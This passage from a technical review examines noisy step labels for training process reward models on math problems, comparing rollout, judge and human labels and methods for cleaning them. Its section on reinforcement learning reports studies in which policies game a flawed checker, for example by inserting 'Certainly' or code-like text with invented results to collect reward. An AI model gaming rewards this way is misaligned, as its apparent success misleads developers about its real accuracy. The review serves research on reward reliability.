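|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | Rollouts | 445,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 273,000 | 33.8 / 99.0 | 9.6 / 45.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 253,000 | 24.2 / 98.4 | 10.9 / 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts plus a large judge model | 1,500,000 | 72.0 / 96.4 | 55.2 / 83.0 |

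On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels passes nearly everything. It finds 4% of the first errors, compared with 29.8% for the PRM trained on human labels, and it passes 95% of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general model with no PRM training, finds 6.9% of the errors when prompted as a judge, so training on the rollout labels brought no visible improvement in finding errors on the hardest problems. The rollout-trained PRM trails the human-trained one by 7 points on GSM8K but by 26 to 29 points on the three harder parts. If the rollouts had missed errors at random, the gap should not depend so strongly on the problems. A completer that recovers from certain kinds of error would better explain the pattern.

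The two PRMs share a base model family, but their training data differ in more than the labels. Different language models wrote the solutions, the Math-Shepherd data include grade-school problems while PRM800K uses competition problems, and the rollout set is larger. The cut-off could also explain the leniency, since a uniform miss rate above one half also makes a PRM lenient without damaging its ranking. Retesting the Math-Shepherd PRM with a recalibrated cut-off would help distinguish the two explanations.

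The two RLHFlow PRMs weaken the case further. Zheng and colleagues say the two were trained in roughly the same way as Math-Shepherd, except for the solution-writing models and objectives. On Omni-MATH, both PRMs reject about half of the correct solutions and still find only a tenth of the errors. Rollout labels do not always make a PRM lenient, so rollouts alone cannot explain the combination of 4% and 95%.

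### Systematic errors in policy training

The clearest controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the mistakes are in the reward and not in a PRM's training labels. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers knew the true reward at every moment. They then corrupted the checker with one rule at a time. Some rules made random mistakes at a fixed rate, while others always made the same mistake when an answer had a particular property. After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times each. The table gives the share of correct answers:

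| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
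| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false alarms did little damage in these runs because the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Systematic missed errors did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a full reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from. Accepting wrong answers that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, since the models could add it to ordinary solutions. When the accepted word was "python", they learned to write code-like text that ended in an invented result. Three repeats of the main experiments and a test on a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

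Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the truth. This checker started with a lower miss rate than the symmetric one but produced worse models, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards consistent over- or underestimates, whereas errors on both sides have no common direction. With both checkers, the miss rate rose to nearly 100% during training. The average error rate is misleading because it does not show where the accepted errors lie and because it is measured on the model's answers before training changes them.

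The consistency of the mistake also mattered. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker.

These results do not carry over directly to PRM training. A policy, the model that learns from rewards, produces its own training data and can shift towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. A PRM learns from a fixed set of solutions, so the miss rate in its labels cannot rise during training. Its score for a kind of error that the labels miss settles at a value such as 0.80 rather than collapsing. The larger danger comes later, if developers use that PRM as a reward and a policy learns to produce the errors it accepts.

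Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such checkers and similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. They cite several replications with natural checkers. When the judge was a language model that approved answers with a typical opening phrase, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

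Their results also complicate the contrast between random and systematic mistakes. Random mistakes sometimes did serious damage, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Some systematic mistakes did almost no damage. Incomplete unit tests that accepted wrong programs raised the reward during training by about 8 points, but held-out accuracy hardly changed and the problem did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had found no way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

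Another result in the review is probably a better guide than the "python" experiment to what consistently missed errors do to a PRM. When the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points with 100%. Like wrong step labels, these mistakes were systematic and fixed in advance, and they did not cause a collapse.

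The evidence on PRMs as rewards is thinner. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of a policy's gain in PRM reward vanished after its answers were rephrased, which suggests that the PRM had rewarded wording as well as logic. In a test by Agrawal and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with a PRM that missed fewer wrong steps, compared with 31.2% with the usual PRM. Gupta and Joshi list the same 31.2% as the result of a collapse from 71.1%, so missing fewer errors seems to have prevented only part of the damage. None of these experiments traces the PRM's mistakes to its step labels. The evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and several important results rest on a single run.

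### Whether missed errors are common enough to matter

Defenders of imperfect labels can reply that subtle missed errors are too rare to matter much. The damage to error localization is limited, because a PRM can lose at most the share of first errors that belong to the missed kind. An otherwise perfect PRM would have a ProcessBench F1 of 97.4 if that share were 5%, and 75 if it were 40%.

The experiments of Egashira and colleagues partly support this reply. In one series, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. When the phrase was "Let me verify", training ended at a true reward of 0.89, about as high as with a correct checker. This phrase initially occurred in 5.9% of OLMo's answers, and those answers were less accurate than average. "Reason step by" was also a sign of worse answers but occurred in 12.8% of answers, and the reward fell to 0.02. A rare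 phrase could also do harm if it went along with correct reasoning. "Add the first" was such a phrase and occurred in only 5.1% of answers, but it spread during training and the reward stalled at 0.72.

How often errors are missed depends on the difficulty of the problems. A rollout labeler is most likely to miss a wrong step when the solution recovers and reaches the right answer. According to counts from Zheng and colleagues, 7 of the 207 erroneous GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench (3%) had a correct final answer. The share was 16% on MATH, 24% on OlympiadBench and 34% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that missed all of these errors and no others would lose about 3 points of accuracy on erroneous GSM8K solutions and 34 points on those from Omni-MATH. These shares are not estimates for any particular training set, because ProcessBench was designed to include equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong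 final answers.

Errors are also harder to spot in harder problems. The first three experts agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of the erroneous GSM8K solutions that the benchmark kept, but in only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. The reply is therefore strongest for grade-school arithmetic, where labelers miss few errors, and weakest for olympiad problems, where they miss more and even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong.

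## The view that automatic labels measure the wrong thing and should be corrected first

Several research groups argue that a rollout label measures the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, whereas the arguments about random and consistent mistakes both assume that the label is meant to record whether the step is correct. A PRM that learned rollout labels perfectly would still have learned the wrong quantity. These groups therefore want developers to correct the labels before adding data or improving the training loss.

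### Correctness and the chance of success

Let V be this chance of success. V is usually higher after a correct step than after a wrong one, but it also depends on the difficulty of the rest of the problem and the skill of the completer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* bases its argument on this dependence. Swapping one completer for another should not change whether a step is correct, but it does change V.

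Sampling more continuations does not solve this problem. If V is 0.1 after a wrong step, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 rises from 57% with eight continuations to 81% with 16 and more than 99% with 64. More samples reduce false alarms but add missed errors, until the label shows only whether the completer can reach the answer at all. The same researchers compared rollout labels with human ones and found poor agreement for both weak and strong completers, regardless of the number of samples.

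One of their examples shows how a later self-correction can hide an error. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. That step is wrong because 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose the completer generates eight continuations from the wrong step, of which six keep the error and answer 484 and two factor 481 and answer 40. The soft label is 0.25, the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 because at least one does. Even a completer that corrects the error only one time in five has an 83% chance of producing a hard label of 1 over eight continuations. A completer that never corrects it produces the right label, 0, so a more careful completer makes the label worse in this case.

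A false alarm can occur in the subtraction 2121₃ − 212₃, with the answer in base 3. The solution correctly converts the numbers to 70 and 23, subtracts to get 47, and converts back to 1202₃. Suppose the completer starts after the second conversion, gets 47, and then writes the base-3 digits in the wrong order, as 2021₃. If this happens in all eight continuations, the conversion of 212₃ to 23 is labeled 0 because of an error two steps later. A completer that makes this error three times in four fails all eight times with probability 10%. Each of the three steps before the error has that chance of a wrong 0, so the chance that at least one of them gets one is 27%.

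A PRM that the researchers trained on rollout labels made both kinds of mistake on these solutions, scoring the step about 481 at 0.889 and the correct conversion of 212₃ at 0.403. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations, so the examples show the mechanism but not how common it is.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, put the effect of self-correction into a formula. Let g_t be the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t. Each step has a "break" probability α_t of introducing an error into valid reasoning and a "repair" probability β_t of fixing an earlier one:

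$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning is valid after step 2, so g₂ = 1, and step 3 has a break probability of 0.9. Then g₃ is 0.1. If step 4 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, g₄ is 0.095 + 0.72 = 0.815. The final answer is probably right although step 3 is probably wrong. A correct outcome is evidence about the state of the reasoning at the end, but only weak evidence about a step that a later one repaired.

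The best controlled evidence for this view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who labeled 860,000 solutions with both rollouts and a judge, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. The table gives ProcessBench F1 for these two PRMs and for two trained on existing data sets.

| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 445,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
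| Rollouts (own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On the two hardest parts, the judge's labels gave about twice the F1 of rollout labels for the same solutions. On GSM8K, rollout labels did better by 13 points. Both results make sense if a rollout-trained PRM predicts the chance of success. On grade-school problems, the completer nearly always reaches the right answer from a correct step, so V is a good stand-in for correctness. On olympiad problems, the completer often fails after correct steps, and the PRM learns to give such steps low scores. The rollout-trained PRM passed 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels.

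The judge's labels were far from perfect. The PRM trained on them found 22.3% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, while the PRM trained on human labels found 29.8% with less than a third as many training solutions. However, the human labels were for different solutions, so only the comparison between rollout labels and judge labels isolates the effect of the labels.

### Keeping only the solutions on which two labelers agree

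Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources through agreement filtering, which they call consensus filtering:

1. Take the first step with a rollout label of 0, or "no error" if there is none.
2. Take the first step that the judge rejects, or "no error" if it rejects none.
3. Keep the solution if the two results are identical, and discard it otherwise.

In the solution about 10101, the rollouts would label the step about 481 as correct after a lucky recovery, while a judge that factors 481 as 13 × 37 would reject it. The filter never relabels anything, so it would discard the whole solution.

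Filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering required much less training than using the judge's labels alone, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy and needs both sets of labels. Most of the improvement over rollout labels may have come from the judge's labels.

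At a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. Their released PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. Its training set is almost six times as large, so label quality is only one possible reason for the gap.

Filtering also affected how the two types of rollout label compared. PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were substantially better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise had hidden the difference. The difference may exist because a step's correctness is not the same as the chance of success from that step. If both labelers accept a step and three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1, which is probably right, while the soft label is 0.375, which still pulls the score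 towards the completer's success rate.

Agreement between labelers is stronger evidence when they pick the same step as the first error than when they both find no error. An eight-step solution has nine possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error", so two labelers that make unrelated mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong step. But labelers that miss an error all give the same label, "no error". If the rollouts and the judge both miss the unjustified assumption that the polynomial's fourth root is 4, the solution stays in the data with every step labeled correct.

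### Discounting answers that depend on a self-correction

A more targeted remedy repairs the label and keeps the solution. The "reflection-aware" correction in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* works as follows:

1. Sample eight continuations from a step and check their final answers, as usual.
2. Give each successful continuation to a judge model, together with the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question. The judge decides whether the continuation had to fix a flaw in that step.
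3. Count a continuation that did so as a failure for that step.
4. Compute the hard label again from the corrected results.

In the example of 10101, the two continuations that noticed 13 × 37 now count as failures, so all eight have failed and the label changes from 1 to 0. The judge must catch every recovery to change the label, because one remaining success keeps it at 1. If the judge catches each recovery independently with probability 0.8, it corrects the label of a wrong step with three recoveries only 51% of the time.

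The correction can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1, so it cannot repair false alarms. A failed continuation contains no sign that the step before it was sound. The correction may also miss errors that no continuation needs to fix, such as the unjustified fourth root in the polynomial problem, where the completer reaches 24 without revising it. The judge might still reject that step, because it is also prompted to check whether the step is logically sound. This instruction makes the method partly a judge label, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the gain came from spotting self-corrections.

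The researchers compared the labels with human labels from the PRM800K test set, using ordinary F1 over steps rather than ProcessBench F1. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, correction improved the labels most when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, raising F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.682. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised these to 0.709 and 0.710. Labels from the math-specialized model that produced the actual training data were better to begin with and improved less, from 0.671 to 0.729 in F1 and from 0.665 to 0.693 in accuracy. After correction, about three in ten labels still disagreed with the human ones.

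The effect on the trained PRM was much larger. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on 128,000 solutions with the original labels and again with the corrected ones. The table shows the change on ProcessBench, and its last column gives each F1 recomputed from the two accuracies.

| Part | Accuracy on erroneous solutions (%) | Accuracy on correct solutions (%) | F1 as published | F1 recomputed |
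|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 → 55.6 | 92.7 → 94.5 | 48.7 → 67.6 | 48.9 → 70.0 |
| MATH | 21.5 → 41.9 | 77.8 → 78.5 | 32.5 → 52.1 | 33.7 → 54.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6 → 22.5 | 60.1 → 61.2 | 20.6 → 28.8 | 20.8 → 32.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9 → 20.8 | 54.6 → 55.7 | 19.9 → 28.5 | 20.9 → 30.3 |
| Average | | | 30.4 → 44.3 | 31.1 → 47.0 |

The published F1 scores do not follow from the published accuracies. The harmonic mean of the accuracies rises from 31.1 to 47.0, while the published F1 rises from 30.4 to 44.3. The mismatch is about a point or less for the first PRM but reaches 4 points for the second, which is too large to be a rounding error, so either the accuracies or the F1 scores contain mistakes. With either set of F1 scores, the correction helped by 14 to 16 points.

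Nearly all of the improvement came from erroneous solutions, where accuracy rose by 8 to 22 points, compared with less than 2 on correct solutions. A method that removes only missed errors should produce this pattern, which supports the claim that self-correction had damaged the labels. The PRM still rejected 44% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. The researchers addressed the remaining noise with an iterative training stage, which raised the scores again.

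### Choosing labels by their reliability

Other groups grade labels by how trustworthy they look and adjust the training accordingly. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for biology, where expert step labels are especially expensive. Its 351,000 solutions answer questions such as whether switching off one gene in a type of cell affects the expression of another. Each step gets labels from a judge under three different prompts and from rollouts, and the majority label is used.

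Each step then gets two scores. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the step's labels. With five labelers, it is 1 when they all agree, 0.84 when they split four to one and 0.76 when they split three to two. Neighborhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps that concern related genes. The steps fall into four groups, depending on whether each score is high or low. Chan and colleagues pick solutions so that the four groups are about equally represented, rather than training only on the group with the best agreement, which consists largely of easy steps. They can also switch off the loss for a whole group. They report competitive performance with fewer labeled steps.

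Self-consensus and neighborhood consensus both depend on agreement alone. If every labeler makes the same mistake on a family of similar steps, those steps all score high on both measures. Chan and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that a step's reliability score equals the probability that its majority label is right. Shared information could also mislead the labelers together, since the judge sees the correct final answer under all three prompts and the rollouts measure success by the same answer.

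Li and colleagues count how many of the 16 continuations behind each "correct" label succeeded. They argue that a label with very few successes often behaves like a flipped one, because the completer probably succeeded by accident or by correcting itself. They use a model to estimate the probability that the completer's true success rate is below a chosen level. If that level is 0.25 and every rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability is 95% for a step with one success in 16 and about 1% for a step with eight.

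They do not drop individual steps. They rank whole solutions by a score that multiplies two factors,

$$\left[\,p(1-p) + 0.05\,\right] \times R$$

where p is the share of steps labeled correct and R is the average success rate of those steps. Take a five-step solution with one step labeled wrong. If the other four have an average success rate of 0.9, it scores 0.189, and if their average is 0.2, it scores 0.042. A solution with no wrong step and an average of 1 scores 0.05. The ranking therefore prefers solutions that contain a wrong step, unless the "correct" labels beside it look doubtful.

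Trained on the best-ranked 10% of solutions, the PRM built on InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full data. Selecting for reliability alone did not help. The 25% of solutions with the highest R gave 62.8, slightly less than a random 25% (63.4), while the 25% with the lowest average success rates gave 64.2. That group has far more steps labeled incorrect, 12.6% against 3.6%, which seems to have mattered more than its noisier labels.

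Relabeling the doubtful steps lowered the score on the full data. It fell from 65.1 to 63.0 when Li and colleagues required at least three successes to label a step 1, and to 61.5 when they used soft labels. They conclude that a low success rate can mean a wrong step with a lucky recovery or a correct step in a hard problem. Because the success rate measures the chance of success and not correctness, distinguishing these cases requires another source of information.

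### Training on a judge's probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues use no rollouts, reference answers or human labels. Their judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scores each candidate position for the first error using the probabilities it assigns to a "correct" mark after every earlier step and an "incorrect" mark after that one. It scores several marked solutions in one prompt, so earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The researchers train a copy of the same model as the PRM, using reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing positions that the judge scores highly. At first, the judge's score was inflated when all the solutions in a prompt had the same verdict, and the researchers had to correct for this.

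The trained PRM beat its own judge on every part of ProcessBench, by 8.5 points on GSM8K (58.3 against 49.8) and by about 13 on each of the two hardest parts. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the joint scoring of several solutions, but their baseline judge scored one solution at a time and had no extra training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of joint scoring and training. The PRM may also have done better because training on thousands of the judge's verdicts can average out the judge's random inconsistencies.

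One of their results complicates the idea that developers should fix the labels first. They also trained a PRM with the same design on the same solutions, but with human labels, and used both PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the human-labeled PRM but ran to the end with the other. With a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, training failed before the end with both PRMs. The researchers have not fully explained why the PRM without human labels was more robust.

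An option that takes fewer resources is to let a PRM label new data and keep only its confident predictions. Gan and colleagues use such a pseudo-label PRM as a baseline and report that their own method, which links step labels to final outcomes through break and repair probabilities, consistently outperforms representative PRMs. Filtering by confidence does little to remove mistakes that the PRM makes consistently. For example, the PRM that scored the step about 481 at 0.889 would give it a new "correct" label under any confidence cut-off up to that value.

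### Mistakes that the labelers share

Most of these remedies rely on a second opinion, so they help only to the extent that the two opinions make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, and the most common answer was chosen. The correlation between mistakes was 0.47 for these models, 0.52 for models of one family, and 0.68 for repeated samples from a single model. On 30 competition problems, four different models together reached 70.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over 32 samples from one model reached 43.3%.

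Liu's figures concern final answers, and step labelers may behave differently. They still give a sense of scale. If two labelers each miss a share m of wrong steps and their mistakes have correlation ρ, both miss the same step with probability

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

The table applies this to m = 0.3 and uses Liu's general formula for four labelers. The middle column gives the miss rate among wrong steps after agreement filtering with two labelers.

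| Correlation of mistakes | Both of two labelers miss the error (%) | Miss rate where the two agree (%) | All four labelers miss it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 0.47 (different families) | 19 | 24 | 11 |
| 0.52 (same family) | 20 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.68 (one model resampled) | 23 | 27 | 18 |

If two labelers' mistakes were independent, requiring them to agree would halve the miss rate. At the correlations Liu measured, it cuts the rate by a tenth to a fifth. Both cleaning studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues and the one that developed the reflection-aware correction, used Alibaba's Qwen models for the continuations and the judge. A judge from another developer would probably help, though perhaps only a little, since 0.47 is not far below 0.52.

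Agreement on a step label is also weaker evidence of correctness than agreement on a final answer. Models that get a sum wrong tend to produce different wrong numbers, so votes for wrong answers are split while votes for the right answer add up. A step label has only two values, so any two labelers that miss an error give the same wrong label.

Filtering by agreement makes the labels worse for the kinds of error that labelers usually miss. If two independent labelers have the miss rates from the earlier example, 10% for calculation errors and 80% for unwarranted assumptions, the miss rate drops to about 1% among the calculation errors on which they agree. Both miss 64% of the unwarranted assumptions and both catch 4%, so the miss rate among those on which they agree rises to 94%. Filtering can also make a good judge's labels worse. If the judge misses 20% of assumptions and the rollouts miss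 80%, the two agree on a miss as often as on a catch, so half of the filtered labels for these errors are wrong, compared with 20% for the judge alone. Filtering can thus lower the overall miss rate while widening the gap in miss rates between error types, which makes systematic noise harmful.

Liu also found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME competition problems, 0.4% of MATH problems, 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems. Liu describes shared errors as a problem mainly for science, but they were more common on OlympiadBench. The shared errors on science questions usually occurred because the models applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit when the question required another. When all four agreed on a science question, they were right only 77% of the time.

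## How often step labels are wrong, and in which direction

Mistakes that labelers share also make label noise hard to measure, because most estimates compare one labeler with another. Nobody has the true labels for a large training set, so researchers plant questions with known answers among the ordinary work, have two people label the same solution, or compare the labels with a smaller set they trust more.

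### What each estimate can and cannot detect

Researchers can test a labeler with planted questions, which are solutions whose errors they have already located, and count how often the labeler marks the same step. The result covers only errors that the researchers found themselves, and they tend to pick clear cases. Uesato and colleagues, for example, screened annotators with solutions on which three of the authors all agreed about the first major mistake. An annotator who does well on these may do much worse on ordinary solutions.

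When two labelers disagree on a step, at least one of them is wrong, but duplicate labeling doesn't detect errors that both labelers miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, 200 of them wrong, a labeler with m = 0.3 and f = 0.05 gets 100 labels wrong. If two such labelers make their mistakes independently, they disagree on about 160 steps, and working backwards from that figure gives a noise estimate of 9%, close to the true 10%. But if both miss the same 60 unwarranted assumptions and only their false alarms are independent, they disagree on only 76 steps, all of them false alarms by one labeler. The estimate then falls to 4%, although each labeler still gets 100 labels wrong.

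Raw agreement also looks high when errors are rare, since two labelers who accept almost everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each of the two labelers assigned their usual mix of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

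Comparing step labels with a more trusted set can show which of two conflicting labels is wrong, so it gives separate miss and false alarm rates. But the trusted set has its own mistakes, and the comparison counts them as errors in the labels being tested. The trusted set may also leave out difficult cases, as ProcessBench does, in which case the labels probably look more accurate than they would on an unselected sample.

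### Human labels

Quality control for PRM800K relied on planted problems with known answers. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labelers had to complete 30 of them before the main phase, and the researchers admitted only those who agreed with the known answers at least 75% of the time. Each of the main phase's ten rounds included 10 to 20 more planted problems at random points. The researchers removed labelers whose quality slipped too far and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes. About 5% of the labels came from an earlier phase, before this screening.

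With only thirty questions, a labeler whose true rate of agreement was 65% would pass the test about 12% of the time, although the later planted questions gave the researchers more chances to notice. The 75% threshold is a minimum for individual labelers on questions the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate the noise in the data. Estimating that would require carefully relabeling a random sample. The published quality control therefore doesn't show what share of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

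The way the researchers chose solutions probably affects the direction of the labeling errors. They mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. Labelers could see the correct answer but no reference solution, so they knew that a solution with a wrong answer contained an error. A labeler who misses the first error in such a solution will more often mark a later step than mark no error at all. Labelers don't have this clue when the final answer is correct.

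Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators, and 21 passed by finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. To measure agreement, the researchers had pairs of annotators label the same solutions for a fifth of the training problems. Four annotators agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time, and a manual check showed that these four had usually made the mistake when a pair disagreed. Removing their work cut the data from 675 problems to 530.

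The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. If their mistakes were independent and two mistaken annotators rarely chose the same step, each was right about 96% of the time. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same problems to decide which annotators to remove.

Agreement was much weaker on the solutions that Uesato and colleagues used for evaluation, all of which had a correct final answer. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was free of errors, but kappa was only 0.34. If both flagged about the same share of solutions, these figures imply that each flagged about 11% and that the other also flagged fewer than half of those. At least one annotator found an error in 31.7% of one model's solutions, while both did in only 7.9%. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a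 wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas a wrong step in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

Some of these disagreements are false alarms. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions that annotators marked as flawed despite a right final answer. They consider one of the five correct. The annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the final answer.

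### Rollout labels

*SCAN* measured rollout noise by labeling the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench and comparing those labels with the experts' labels. The completers were two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models specialized for mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer set hard labels from eight continuations per step, and its solve rate came from 16 attempts at each problem from the beginning.

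A label places the first error too early when the completer fails all eight times after a correct step. *SCAN* found these false alarms mainly on problems that the completer rarely solved. If the completer succeeds one time in five from any correct step, it fails all eight times with probability 17%, and a solution with four correct steps before its first error gets an early flag 52% of the time. If the completer succeeds half the time, such a solution gets an early flag less than 2% of the time.

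Labels that place the first error too late are missed errors. For the larger Qwen model, they were concentrated on problems it usually solved. Even on those problems, the labels that flagged an error were usually close to the right step. Most of the misplaced ones came after it, with fewer at greater distances. This would be expected if recovery becomes harder as later steps build on the error. For example, if the completer recovers 20% of the time right after the wrong step, then 10% and 5% of the time after the next two steps, the label falls on the right step with probability 17%, one step late with 36%, two steps late with 31% and later still with 16%.

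Rollouts always flag a solution with a wrong final answer at some point, because the completer has nothing left to repair after the last step. They can therefore miss an error altogether only if the solution ends in the right answer. *SCAN* describes such errors as noise that rollouts cannot handle effectively. Among solutions that the rollouts passed as fully correct, fewer contained errors when the completer had a high solve rate.

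*SCAN* reports an overall "noise ratio" of 56.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It does not define the ratio, which most likely means the share of solutions in which the labels misplace the first error. Three of the four parts of ProcessBench are competition problems, so the ratio should be lower for training data with easier problems.

Its cleaning procedure, which includes dropping problems that the completer rarely solves, reduced the ratio to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. The difference fits the pattern of early and late flags. Dropping hard problems removes most early flags but keeps the easy problems on which the stronger Qwen model repairs errors and flags them late.

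Rollout labels may also miss some kinds of error more than others. In a sample of 60 errors from ProcessBench, a PRM trained on *SCAN*'s cleaned labels correctly handled 15 of 20 calculation errors, 10 of 20 conceptual errors and 9 of 20 logical errors. This is weak evidence about the labels because these results measure the PRM's mistakes, not the labels' mistakes, and a gap as large as 15 versus 9 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

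### How one misplaced first error spreads

A rollout labeler chooses the position of the first error in each solution, and that position determines the labels of the other steps. If the true first error is at step 4 and the labeler places it at step 7, steps 4, 5 and 6 are all labeled "correct", even though step 4 is the error and steps 5 and 6 build on it. The table compares this case with the opposite mistake in a ten-step solution, where every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong.

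| Mistake | If developers delete steps after the first 0 | If they label all later steps 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True error at step 4, label at step 7 | 3 of 7 labels wrong, all missed errors | 3 of 10 labels wrong, all missed errors |
| True error at step 7, label at step 4 | 1 of 4 labels wrong, a false alarm | 3 of 10 labels wrong, all false alarms |

Deletion therefore makes the noise more one-sided. If labelers placed errors three steps late as often as three steps early, the second rule would produce as many missed errors as false alarms, but the first would produce three missed errors for every false alarm.

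The spread also explains why noise rates for solutions and for steps can differ greatly. If labelers misplaced the first error by two steps in half of all ten-step solutions, only 10% of the step labels would be wrong under the second rule. *SCAN*'s 52% is therefore probably not comparable with the earlier finding that about a third of a strong completer's step labels disagreed with human ones.

Labelers who read a solution in order can also mark an error later than it occurred. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a wrong step may look acceptable given the steps before it and conflict only with later ones. A solution might omit negative values of x at step 4 and reach a contradiction only at step 7.

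The paper separates two tests for each step: whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next one. A checker that uses only the first test never raises an alarm earlier than one that uses both, and sometimes raises it later. The proof covers ideal checkers, so it doesn't show how often real labelers are late. It applies most directly to labelers that judge each step before they see the next, because a labeler that has read the whole solution can go back and mark the earlier step.

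### Judge labels

ProcessBench also tests judges directly, because they do the same task there as when they label training data. *SCAN* lists results for several large models prompted as judges. Each pair below again gives accuracy on erroneous solutions first, then on correct ones.

| Judge | GSM8K (%) | Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
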